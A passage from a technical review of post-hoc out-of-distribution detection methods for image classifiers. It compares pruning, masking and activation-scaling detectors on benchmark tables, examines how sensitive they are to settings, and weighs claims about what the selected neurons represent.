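and multiplies every activation by e^r before calculating the energy score, leaving the weights alone. ASH-S, the version of ASH that Hassan and colleagues describe as the best, uses the same factor but first sets the smaller activations to zero.

Suppose s_2 includes only the largest of four activations. An image with activations (3, 1, 1, 1) has r = 6/3 = 2, so SCALE multiplies its activations by 7.4. An image with activations (6, 0, 0, 0) has the same total but r = 1, so its factor is only 2.7. SCALE therefore gives a larger factor to images whose activation is spread over many neurons. This is similar to how LINe favours many active neurons, but SCALE's factor uses neither the last layer's weights nor any statistics from ID data.

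Two methods from 2026 use information that a convolutional network discards when it averages each neuron's map of responses over the image. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each map, clips that value, sums the results over all neurons and multiplies the detection score by the total. DAVIS changes the feature vector, either replacing each average with the maximum or adding a multiple of the standard deviation to it.

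Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst and the older methods on the same networks. The Catalyst row uses the maximum of each map:

| Method | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57.48% | 87.05% | 35.50% | 94.17% |
| DICE | 35.65% | 90.94% | 30.98% | 94.69% |
| DICE + ReAct | 25.41% | 94.10% | 19.65% | 96.50% |
| ASH | 22.83% | 95.12% | 20.96% | 95.95% |
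| SCALE | 21.89% | 95.32% | 21.05% | 96.19% |
| Catalyst + ReAct | 17.64% | 95.93% | 13.19% | 97.59% |

These results are from the older suites, with a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. DICE alone performs much worse than the scaling methods, but DICE with ReAct slightly outperforms them on CIFAR-10. In Xu and Yang's table, LINe and ITP + ReAct have ImageNet FPR95 values of 20.70% and 20.39%, which are about the same as SCALE's and worse than Catalyst + ReAct's. Differences of a point or two between the two tables mean little, since the rerun baselines vary by as much.

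Xu and Yang write that ITP consistently surpasses ASH. On the older ImageNet suite, ITP has a very slightly better average FPR95 than the best version of ASH (22.51% against 22.73%) but a worse AUROC (94.55% against 95.12%). On OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, ASH outperforms even ITP + ReAct in both groups.

The gap is wider on near-OOD images. In the DAVIS tests with a ResNet-50, SCALE averages 81.4% AUROC over SSB-hard and NINCO, compared with 75.9% for energy and 75.2% for DICE. ITP's OpenOOD result on the same two sets is 77.4%. Changing how the network is trained can help about as much as scaling. Zhang and colleagues raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16% using a network trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each training image.

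DAVIS adds almost nothing to SCALE on these two sets, reaching 81.5%. Its larger near-OOD lead in Hassan and colleagues' averages comes from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool a ResNet-50 that uses MSP. Zhang and colleagues distrust the set for this reason. When Hassan and colleagues compare DAVIS with AdaSCALE on the ResNet-50 ImageNet benchmark, AdaSCALE's FPR95 is 4.52 points lower.

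DICE is still useful when combined with the newer methods. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Hassan and colleagues got their lowest FPR95, 10.46%, by applying DICE's mask to the maximum of each feature map, compared with 30.92% for ordinary DICE and 21.74% for SCALE. But ordinary DICE already beats the energy score on that network, so the combination may not work as well on the ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD.

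## How results depend on settings, architecture and kind of shift

DICE outperforms the energy score on one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 but does worse than it on another. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs to know how much a published result depends on the settings, the network and the kind of out-of-distribution input.

### How the researchers chose their settings

Every masking method needs at least one number that its formulas don't determine, such as the share of weights to remove. The researchers chose these numbers in quite different ways:

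| Method | What has to be set | Images used to choose | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Share of weights removed | Random noise | 6 |
| ITP | Share of weights removed, z-score threshold | Random noise | 200 combinations |
| OPNP | Shares of weights and neurons removed at both ends | 50,000 OOD images from ImageNet-21k | Up to 3,528 combinations |
| LINe | Shares of neurons and weights removed, clipping threshold | No separate images described | On ImageNet, 25 combinations of shares and 7 thresholds |

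Xu and Yang tuned ITP on noise images, drawing every pixel from a normal distribution, and picked the setting with the lowest FPR95 on those images. Sun and Li used the same kind of noise for DICE.

The tuning data helped OPNP more. Its OOD tuning images came from ImageNet-21k, the full collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes are drawn. The collection's other categories include many plants, and one of OPNP's four OOD test sets consists of plants, so the tuning images may have resembled some of the test images. Chen and colleagues describe the ID half of their validation set as "50000 test ID samples", and these are probably the same 50,000 test ID images used for their final results.

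### How much the settings matter

DICE tolerates a wide range of settings. On ImageNet, Sun and Li measured these average FPR95 values:

| Weights removed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 58.41% | 40.25% | 34.70% | 34.58% | 34.75% | 40.10% | 75.79% |

On CIFAR-10, FPR95 stayed between 21.75% and 21.92% as the share rose from 10% to 90%, then jumped to 57.57% at 99%. The share chosen using noise images was 70%, which gave an FPR95 only 0.17 points worse than the best value.

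ITP's FPR95 on ImageNet ranges from 22.51% to 40.23% in 29 of 30 settings. The remaining setting gives 73.19%, which makes ITP look much more fragile. That setting uses a z-score threshold of 0.5, below the range of 1.1 to 3.0 that Xu and Yang searched when tuning on noise. The setting they chose from that search was the best of the 30.

LINe's results on ImageNet are harder to trust. Ahn and colleagues report these FPR95 values:

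| Weights removed | 10% of neurons removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.70% | 25.41% | 27.75% | 26.75% | 27.64% |
| 30% | 28.43% | 24.36% | 27.17% | 26.10% | 27.46% |
| 50% | 27.45% | 25.90% | 26.28% | 27.78% | 33.69% |
| 70% | 33.32% | 27.45% | 25.81% | 25.93% | 27.45% |
| 90% | 24.54% | 24.55% | 24.74% | 24.79% | 27.56% |

The published result, 20.70%, is the best value in the table by more than three points. The median is 26.75%, about the same as DICE with ReAct (27.25%) and slightly worse than OPNP (25.93%). In the first column, FPR95 rises, falls, rises and falls again as LINe removes more weights. With more than 35,000 OOD images, sampling error should be only about a quarter of a point, so these changes are probably real for this network and these test sets. There is no evidence that the same setting would be best for other unfamiliar images.

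On the smaller datasets, LINe does better than DICE with ReAct at all 25 settings. Its results range from 14.72% to 15.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.67% to 42.14% on CIFAR-100.

Ahn and colleagues advise users to prune more from networks that are more overparameterised, meaning larger than their task requires. As a sign of overparameterisation, they count the neurons that rank in the top 10% for many classes. In their CIFAR-10 network, 23.39% of neurons do so for more than 30% of the classes, compared with 0.58% for CIFAR-100 and 0.15% for ImageNet. With a cutoff of 20% of the classes, however, CIFAR-100 has the highest share, at 26.90% against 24.56% for CIFAR-10. Because the order of the networks depends on the cutoff, this measure is a weak guide to how much to prune.

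### Why tuning on OOD images weakens a result

A detector has to handle inputs that nobody anticipated. If its designers tune it on OOD images, the result shows how well it works when they already have examples of the inputs it will receive. Tuning on those examples can also favour a setting that fails on other kinds of OOD input.

In the four-neuron example, tuning DICE on the OOD image (1, 1, 3, 3) would favour the mask that keeps two weights. With that mask, DICE accepts the OOD image (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), which the unmasked classifier would have detected.

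Random noise is also a kind of OOD input, but it contains no information about the test sets. Using it to choose settings barely reduced detection performance in the DICE and ITP experiments. This is good evidence for the older suites, where most OOD images differ plainly from the training classes, but weaker evidence for near-OOD inputs, such as animals similar to those in the training classes, because noise looks nothing like them.

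### Networks with negative activations

Most results so far come from ResNets and DenseNets, whose final activations are never negative. In vision transformers and many newer convolutional networks, these activations can be negative, which changes what an average contribution means.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on half of the ID images and −2 on the other half. Its average activation is 0, so DICE assigns a contribution of 0 to all of the neuron's weights, even though a weight of 1 changes the logit by 2 on every image. OPNP averages the sizes of activations and LINe averages the sizes of contributions, so neither has this problem. ITP averages within each class, so positive and negative values cancel only if the sign varies among images of that class. Clipping limits large positive activations but not large negative ones, which raise a logit just as much when multiplied by a negative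 weight.

Guglielmo and Masana tested DICE and several activation-editing methods on eight combinations of dataset and network. They chose the older methods' settings on OOD images. These are AUROC values averaged over OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, with RAS standing for their own method, Ranked Activation Shift:

| ID data and network | Energy | DICE | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
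| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 82.27% | 89.31% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 79.80% | 80.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 87.19% | 88.13% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 83.80% | 87.15% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 43.32% | 84.27% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 57.78% | 77.87% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
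| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 58.10% | 80.85% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 75.53% | 79.12% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

DICE does worse than the energy score on seven of the eight models and better only on the vision transformer. On EfficientNet-B0 it is worse than chance. A DICE mask that removes nothing gives the energy score, so DICE should not have ended 33 points below it unless the search left out very low pruning rates or the tuning images were unrepresentative.

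Negative activations probably aren't the whole reason for this failure. EfficientNet uses the SiLU activation function, whose output never falls below about −0.28, so its features are at most slightly negative. The transformer's features have no such limit, yet DICE helps there, as it did on the transformer that Chen and colleagues tested. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ReLU by adding or removing it while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

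The cause is clearer for SCALE, which multiplies activations by e^r, where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. If no activation is negative, r is at least 1 and SCALE enlarges the activations. But negative activations can make r negative. For activations of (3, 1, −2, −4), with only the largest in the second sum, r is −2/3, and SCALE roughly halves the activations. ASH-S uses the same factor and had AUROC values between 23% and 33% on the transformer and the two ConvNeXt networks, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than ImageNet images.

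SCALE's reasoning can also fail on networks with a ReLU. Its theory requires the ratio of mean to standard deviation to be higher for ID activations than for OOD ones. Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition on the four ResNet combinations in the table and found that it fails for three. In those three, removing small activations separates ID from OOD data better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles.

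### Ranked Activation Shift

RAS avoids these problems by using only the order of a new image's activations. In advance, it sorts the activations of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists into one reference profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the first value of the profile, the second largest with the second value, and so on. The detection score is the energy score computed from these replaced activations. RAS has no threshold or pruning rate to tune, needs no class labels, and improves on the energy score even when the profile is built from only a few images.

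In the four-neuron example, every familiar image has the sorted activations (3, 0.2, 0.2, 0), so this is the profile. If RAS breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered neuron, the scores are:

| Activations | After RAS | Energy score before | Energy score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), class A | (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2) | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), OOD | (3, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | 8.00 | 6.00 |
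| (1, 1, 3, 3), OOD | (0.2, 0, 3, 0.2) | 6.19 | 3.63 |
| (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), OOD | (3, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | 3.99 | 6.00 |

RAS makes (1, 1, 3, 3) easy to detect because the wrong neurons come first, but it makes (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2) harder to detect because the profile allows only one strong activation, which removes the evidence for the second class.

RAS has the best FPR95 in seven of the eight combinations but the best AUROC in only five, so Guglielmo and Masana's claim that it outperforms every compared method in all but one combination holds only for FPR95. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, four of the other methods have a better AUROC. The main strength of RAS is that it never does worse than the energy score, whereas DICE, ReAct and SCALE each do at least once.

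The improvement comes from a smaller spread of scores. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, RAS reduces the gap between the average ID and OOD energy scores from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviation also falls, from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from about 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, so the gap grows from roughly 1.4 times the typical spread to roughly 1.7 times. These measurements directly support Sun and Li's variance argument for DICE, which relies on the same effect.

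On ImageNet, raising activations that fall below the profile increases AUROC by 2.17 points, and lowering those above it increases AUROC by 2.01 points. Doing both gains 2.86 points. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone gains 1.53 points, but doing both gains only 0.20.

Comparing the profiles also helps explain why methods that limit large values work inconsistently. In the ImageNet ResNet-50, OOD images produce stronger top activations than ID images, as ReAct assumes, but in the ResNet-18 networks they produce weaker ones. ITP's z-score test also flags unusually large values, so it may remove less in the ResNet-18 networks.

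### Markings in a colour the classifier looks for

The benchmarks mostly test new classes, but Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied unexpected marks, such as ink drawn on skin next to a lesion. They found that most detectors pick up a mark more easily when its colour is similar to that of the region the classifier relies on.

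Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks and three architectures. The main benchmarks use a ResNet-18 that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign and was trained on images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The researchers labelled the marks in 11,355 images by colour, and counted red ink and red, orange or yellow charts as similar to the reddish lesions. The classifier's accuracy dropped by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

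The study covers DICE, GradNorm, NAC and PCX but not LINe, OPNP, ITP or NERO. These are AUROC values averaged over 25 training runs:

| Method | Similar ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 69.0% | 71.3% | 59.1% | 57.0% |
| GradNorm | 75.6% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 71.4% |
| ReAct | 64.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| NAC | 39.6% | 37.3% | 53.9% | 53.0% |
| PCX | 75.6% | 64.8% | 95.2% | 94.5% |

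Colour has no overall effect on DICE here, because DICE does slightly worse when the ink is similar in colour and slightly better when the charts are, and the two differences cancel out. When the colour was dissimilar, methods that use the output or the last layer's inputs lost 1.5 points on average, while methods that use hidden features lost 7.1.

A small drop in performance means little if the detector barely works. DICE separates images with charts from ordinary ones only slightly better than chance, while PCX, which can use earlier layers, reaches 95%. The last layer of a network that only has to tell malignant from benign may keep little information about an object beside the lesion. NAC did poorly partly because the test used only the final pooled features instead of the four stages that NAC was designed to combine.

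In photographs of pills and metal nuts from a collection of industrial defects, DICE was worse at detecting ink of a dissimilar colour. Its AUROC fell from 87.63% to 82.56% on pills and from 63.52% to 48.98% on nuts, while GradNorm's fell by less than 1.1 points on each. Only 18 pills and 16 nuts had ink, so these figures are imprecise even though the network was retrained 25 times.

To test whether the classifier's focus causes the effect, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and then added small squares to test images. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from their usual values, found bright squares more easily than dark ones, by 6.31 AUROC points. When they trained the networks on X-rays altered to darken the heart, the detector found dark squares more easily,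 by 4.28 points. This is strong evidence of causation for that detector, but they didn't report the same experiment for DICE.

Varying the colours of the training images did not reliably improve detection. Slight variation left DICE's AUROC on dissimilar ink almost unchanged but lowered it by 7.2 points on similar ink. The researchers reported results from the setting that worked best for each type of mark, so a user who has to choose one setting in advance should expect lower figures.

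### Corrupted images of known classes

The ink study counts an altered image of a known class as OOD. Full-spectrum detection, an extension of the OpenOOD benchmark, counts such images as ID, so a detector should accept them while still rejecting new classes.

In this much harder setting, Guglielmo and Masana report an average AUROC of 66.67% for the energy score on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, down from 84.03% on the ordinary benchmark. DICE falls less, from 83.80% to 71.43%, and GradNorm falls least, from about 83% to 75.17%. DICE thus goes from slightly worse than the energy score to almost five points better.

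Nearly all of DICE's advantage over the energy score comes from far-OOD images. Its AUROC on the iNaturalist plants is 82.52%, against 74.01% for the energy score, but the two are level at about 60% on the near-OOD set NINCO. DICE's average FPR95 is slightly worse, at 70.41% against 68.82%. On ImageNet-200, its lead in AUROC shrinks to 1.7 points.

Guglielmo and Masana also tested whether editing the features harms classification, using CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions such as reduced contrast. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unedited network for all the methods they compared. This test provides little information about detection, because accuracy doesn't measure whether the detector accepts the corrupted images.

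The ink study and the full-spectrum benchmark require opposite answers for the same altered image, so no detector can satisfy both. A sensible target for detection is whether the classifier still labels the image correctly, but neither test defines its target that way.

### Inputs altered on purpose

Ahn and colleagues report no tests of LINe on adversarial inputs, which are inputs that somebody has changed slightly to mislead a network. The main experiments on OPNP and ITP don't include such inputs either.

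Judging by their formulas, DICE, ITP and LINe may all have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. DICE's mask is fixed, so an attacker who knows the network could raise the DICE score in essentially the same way as the ordinary energy score, by strengthening the neurons with large positive weights that the mask keeps. ITP would delete a few greatly enlarged contributions, but it tests each contribution separately. An attacker who raised several hundred of them by half a standard deviation each could increase a logit while most of them stayed below the threshold. LINe's clipping has the same weakness, because it limits the size of each activation but not the number of active neurons. Experiments are needed to show whether small changes to an image can produce such patterns.

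### Variation between training runs

The trained network is another source of uncertainty. *Average of Pruning* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured AUROC throughout a ResNet-18's training on CIFAR-10. Near the end, test accuracy was stable but AUROC swung sharply, so stopping slightly earlier or later could give a much better or worse detector. The energy score did not remove these swings. Small random changes to the finished network's weights also made AUROC vary sharply.

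In their CIFAR-10 results, average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 50.00% ± 0.50 for MSP, 35.15% ± 3.43 for the energy score and 34.63% ± 2.80 for ReAct, while classification accuracy varied by only 0.11 points. The energy score, which DICE, LINe, OPNP and ITP all use, performed better than MSP but much less consistently. GradNorm's AUROC was 50.04% ± 5.55, compared with the 93.49% that Hassan and colleagues got from another ResNet-18. This large gap makes it more likely that GradNorm depends heavily on the training recipe.

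AUROC also declined during training once the network made almost no training errors. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which one feature distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs and d weak features are common to both. As d grows, the classifier becomes more accurate, but the common features make up more of its output. Their theorem keeps the rejection threshold fixed, which exaggerates the harm because the scores of familiar inputs rise too. With their example values, AUROC rises from about 64% with no common features to about 67% with 10,000, then falls modestly to about 61% with 50,000.

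One remedy for unstable detection is to average the network's weights over the later part of training. The method also repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains the network. Unlike DICE, it prunes the whole network by weight size and isn't post hoc. It could be combined with a contribution mask, but the mask would have to be recomputed for the new network.

Variation between runs has been measured to some extent for DICE on the CIFAR datasets. The main ImageNet results for LINe, OPNP and ITP with a ResNet-50 all come from downloaded weights, with no measure of variation across retrained networks. Comparing methods on the same network removes some of this variation, since a network on which the energy score does badly may be bad for all of them. But it can't show whether ITP with ReAct would keep its narrow lead over LINe on a separately trained ResNet-50.

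## What the selected neurons and weights encode

A high contribution score alone doesn't show that a neuron stands for something recognisable, such as a beak or a wheel. Suppose a neuron responds to blue sky. Most airplane photographs contain sky, so the neuron adds a lot to the airplane logit, and its feature is easy to name. But it adds just as much for a photograph of a kite in the sky, so it may make kites harder to detect as out-of-distribution. Another neuron might respond to a mixture of edges and grids that is hard to describe briefly, yet separate airplanes from kites well.

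Affecting a logit, helping detection and representing a nameable feature are therefore separate properties, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about a neuron | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It affects a logit | Set the neuron to zero and record the change. In the last layer, this equals weight times activation. |
| It helps detection | Compare detection with and without the neuron on several kinds of OOD image, and remove other neurons as a control. |
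| It represents a nameable feature | Describe the feature, predict from the description which new images activate the neuron, and check that removing the feature from an image lowers the activation. |

The masking experiments mostly test whole masks, so even their evidence about detection rarely concerns a single neuron.

### LINe's class-specific neurons

LINe keeps the neurons with the highest contribution scores for each class. Ahn and colleagues call these "class-specific neurons" and write that they hold the essential concepts for recognising the class. They argue that an OOD image can't activate most of these neurons because it shows different concepts.

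In LINe's supplement, Ahn and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the neurons with high scores for a class must represent its essential concepts. Network Dissection, a method that matches neurons to labelled visual concepts, had linked neurons in deep layers to concepts such as "window", and a later method, HINT, had found more abstract concepts such as "mammal". Khakzar and colleagues had connected neurons with high Shapley values to critical parts of the input. Ahn and colleagues don't examine which images or image parts activate the neurons that LINe selects. Their conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier findings, because the sky neuron has a clear meaning and a high score for "airplane" even though sky isn't essential to airplanes.

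The overlap figures that they use as a sign of overparameterisation are more direct evidence on whether these neurons are class-specific. They give the share of neurons that rank in the top 10% for many classes at once:

| In the top 10% for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of classes | 24.56% | 26.90% | 1.70% |
| More than 30% of classes | 23.39% | 0.58% | 0.15% |

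On CIFAR-10, almost none of the top neurons are specific to one class. Of the 342 neurons in the network's feature vector, 80 (23.39%) rank in the top 10% for at least four of the ten classes. The top 10% has about 34 places per class, or 340 in total, and these 80 neurons take at least 320 of them. Another four neurons rank that high for exactly three classes, which leaves at most about eight places for neurons that rank that high for only one or two. If the places were distributed at random, only about 1.3% of neurons would rank in the top 10% for four or more classes.

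The ImageNet figures look better, but they don't show that the neurons are class-specific either. Each class has about 205 top neurons out of 2,048, so the average neuron ranks in the top 10% for about 100 of the 1,000 classes. A neuron that ranks in the top 10% for 200 classes still isn't counted in either row.

The overlap measures how many classes a neuron influences, which doesn't determine what it responds to. A neuron that responds to fur could matter to several animal classes and still have a clear meaning, though Ahn and colleagues regard widely shared neurons as a source of noise. LINe's scores also ignore sign, so a neuron that raises one class's logit and lowers those of three others can rank high for all four.

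### Missing familiar features

LINe's reasoning resembles the 2022 familiarity hypothesis that logit-based detectors succeed mainly because OOD images lack familiar features, not because the network recognises new ones.

The researchers who proposed it trained a DenseNet on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images of the known classes produced about 10 activations above 1 on average, while images of the new classes produced about 6. To find out whether the objects themselves caused this difference, they trained another classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and used seven others, including cats and buses, as OOD data. They then blurred the object in each known image but not the background. They called neurons that became less active "presence features" and neurons that became more active "absence features".

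Next they compared each neuron's contribution on an OOD image with its average contribution on images of a known class. In the notation for average activations, the shortfall of neuron i is

δ_i = w_ic A_ic − w_ic h_i(x).

Summed over all neurons, the shortfalls equal the average logit of class c on its own images minus the OOD image's logit for that class. For the OOD image with the smallest top logit, they were:

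| | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Presence features | 6.23 | 0.13 |
| Absence features | 0.05 | 1.11 |

Presence features with positive weights supply 83% of this total, as the hypothesis predicts. They also accounted for nearly all the variation in the detection score across the 857 OOD images. For the OOD images that the detector scored as most familiar, these features' shortfall was negative, meaning they contributed more than they do on an average known image. *DICE*-style masks would keep these contributions. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a related failure, in which a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one.

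Blurring changes the object directly, so it provides much better evidence than a ranking does that a neuron responds to the object. It doesn't identify which feature the neuron encodes, because a neuron that responds to both eyes and wheels would also count as a presence feature. The detector in this experiment was also weak, with an AUROC of 67.1%. Missing features can't explain every network's behaviour, since Guglielmo and Masana found that OOD images produce stronger top activations than ID images in an ImageNet ResNet-50.

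The hypothesis implies that hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms. When the researchers compared blurred known images with unblurred new ones, AUROC fell to 54.0%, barely above chance. An image that contains both a known and an unknown object should cause a missed detection, because the known object supplies all the familiar features.

Training on more classes should help detection, because the network learns more specific features that an out-of-distribution input can lack. On CIFAR-100, the researchers took ten known and ten new classes and added the other 80 classes to the training data. AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%, and many neurons became more specialised. Five neurons were strongly active on 2% or fewer of the known images, whereas no neuron had been strongly active on fewer than 20% without the extra classes. The small number of classes in CIFAR-10, only ten, may also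 help explain why Ahn and colleagues found so much overlap there.

If the hypothesis is right, a mask should be able to delete many weights without losing much of the signal. Deleting every negative weight in the example above would reduce the total shortfall only from 7.53 to 6.28. But the hypothesis gives no obvious reason for masking to improve detection, and in the same researchers' tests masking generally didn't. DICE's AUROC was 0.3 to 4.3 points lower than that of the full network's largest logit in four of five tests, and 0.1 points higher in the fifth.

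DICE's large gains on the older suites therefore need a further explanation. Some OOD images may activate the whole layer weakly, so their negative contributions shrink along with the positive ones and the logit falls less than if only the positive ones shrank. Deleting the negative weights would remove this compensation. That would fit Sun and Li's finding that deleting the lowest tenth of contributions widened the gap between ID and OOD logits on CIFAR-100.

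### Information that classification doesn't need

In apparent contrast, Koda and colleagues found that weights with no use for classification often help OOD detection. In their tests, pruning a trained network helped a detector based on distances between hidden features more than it helped detectors based on logits. Pruned networks also tended to extract global features of the input, which helped with OOD inputs very different from the training data. They conclude that a weight's importance shouldn't depend only on how much it affects classification error.

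The two findings are compatible. A logit-based detector relies mostly on familiar features because it can use a feature only through the weights that connect it to known classes. A distance-based detector can use any difference in the hidden features, even one that doesn't affect the predicted class. DICE and LINe rank weights and neurons by their effect on the logits, so their rankings would miss such a difference. Neither finding shows what the useful weights represent.

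Training may also discard such information before a detector can use it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained on data from a single domain, such as medical images. It divides an input x into class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of the class features. If all the training images are X-rays, for example, the fact that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to distinguish one disease from another.

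They model training as the search for a representation z that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity contains about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term penalises keeping information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the balance. If z keeps domain features, the first term grows but I(z; y) doesn't. The best representation that still determines the label therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0. In the extreme case, the network no longer represents whether an image is an X-ray.

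This theorem describes an ideal that real training may not reach, and Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial loss of information. The theorem also does not lead directly to a conclusion about detection, because the loss depends only on the training images and so does not determine how the network represents an image from another domain.

The experiments show that the networks lose much of the domain information, but not all of it. Networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on single-domain data had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains and 61.8% on new classes from the same domain. Images from other domains were therefore still easier to detect, which would be surprising if all the domain information had been lost.

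A nearest-neighbour detector using pretrained features without fine-tuning did better on other domains (0.9%) than on new classes within the domain (79.7%). Yang and colleagues therefore use pretrained features to reject images from other domains, then apply a detector based on the fine-tuned classifier to the rest. This works because the two sets of features contain different information. Masking the fine-tuned classifier's last layer cannot recover domain information that its features lack.

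ImageNet covers many domains, so the theorem has little bearing on the main benchmarks. It is more relevant to narrow classifiers such as the skin-lesion network in the ink study, where DICE detected colour charts only slightly better than chance.

### Explaining a detector through concepts

In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) look for concepts that explain a detector's decisions. They represent each concept as a direction in the features of a convolutional layer and score how strongly an image's features point in that direction. A small network then approximates the original features from these scores alone, and the detector and the remaining layers of the classifier run on the approximated features.

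If the detector works equally well on the rebuilt features, the concepts contain the information it needs. Choi and colleagues measure this as detection completeness:

completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 50%) / (AUROC with original features − 50%).

For example, a detector whose AUROC falls from 90% to 80% keeps 30 of its 40 points above chance (50%), so its completeness is 0.75. The concepts are also trained to have clearly different scores on inputs the detector accepts and inputs it rejects.

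Choi and colleagues rank the concepts with a modified Shapley value based on detection completeness. It measures how much a concept contributes to detection, whereas LINe's scores measure a neuron's effect on a class. The difference matters in practice because they found that concepts learned to explain the classifier could not be used directly to explain the detector.

They illustrate the method with the energy score on images that a classifier labels "dolphin". Two of the most important concepts are "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". If the second concept is named correctly, the detector's decisions depend partly on the background, and it could score a different animal in the sea as more in-distribution than it should.

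However, completeness doesn't show that the labels are right. The scores could contain enough information to rebuild the features even if a label such as "wavy surface of the sea" were a poor description. The method also needs a set of OOD images to learn the concepts, so the explanation may not hold for other kinds of OOD input.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for meaningful features. Oh and colleagues used one to represent a vision transformer's final feature vector with 7,680 features, 128 of which are active for each image. They report that different ImageNet classes share almost no core features, except for related classes such as cat breeds.

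The claim that core features are unique to a class is too strong. A class's core features are its top 5%, or 384 features, so at most 20 classes could have completely separate sets. With 1,000 classes, the average feature belongs to 50 core sets. Two classes share about 19 core features on average, which is a small overlap but roughly what one would expect by chance.

Oh and colleagues' detector compares how an image's activation is distributed over the most important features of its predicted class with the usual distribution for that class. OOD images tend to have a flatter distribution. On OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, the detector averaged 40.96% FPR95, the best of the 13 methods they compared, and 87.26% AUROC, the second best. This is evidence that the features help detection, but they did not examine what individual features represent, leaving that to future work.

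Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested both how well autoencoder features detect out-of-distribution images and what those features mean. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of several layers. Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. On a vision transformer, the score achieved an AUROC of 92.4% over eight sets of new classes, compared with 89.4% for the best other method and 70.8% for the energy score.

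The results were less impressive on a ResNet-50, where their method averaged 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for the best other method. It did worse than the energy score on the near-OOD sets SSB-hard (64.3% against 72.1%) and NINCO (78.4% against 79.7%). Much of the improvement on the transformer may come from the additional layers. A nearest-neighbour detector gained even more from intermediate layers, including when it used raw activations without an autoencoder, although its final results were worse.

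Karmacharya and colleagues named the features by showing GPT-5.5 the training images that activated each feature most strongly and asking for a short description. They then asked it whether the descriptions of the most active features fitted 200 ID images, 200 images of new classes and 200 altered images of known classes. The descriptions fitted ID images more often than either kind of OOD image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

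This is evidence about meaning, but it isn't decisive. The descriptions come from ID training images, so they should fit other ID images better than OOD images. GPT-5.5 was also told to reject a description only if it was clearly wrong. A more informative test would check whether a description fits images that activate the feature better than it fits similar images that don't.

Tests like this also need an untrained network as a control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. If the descriptions fitted an untrained network almost as well, they would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

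### Do single neurons have single meanings?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). If LINe kept such a neuron for the class "cat", a car could activate it strongly even if cars were not a training class.

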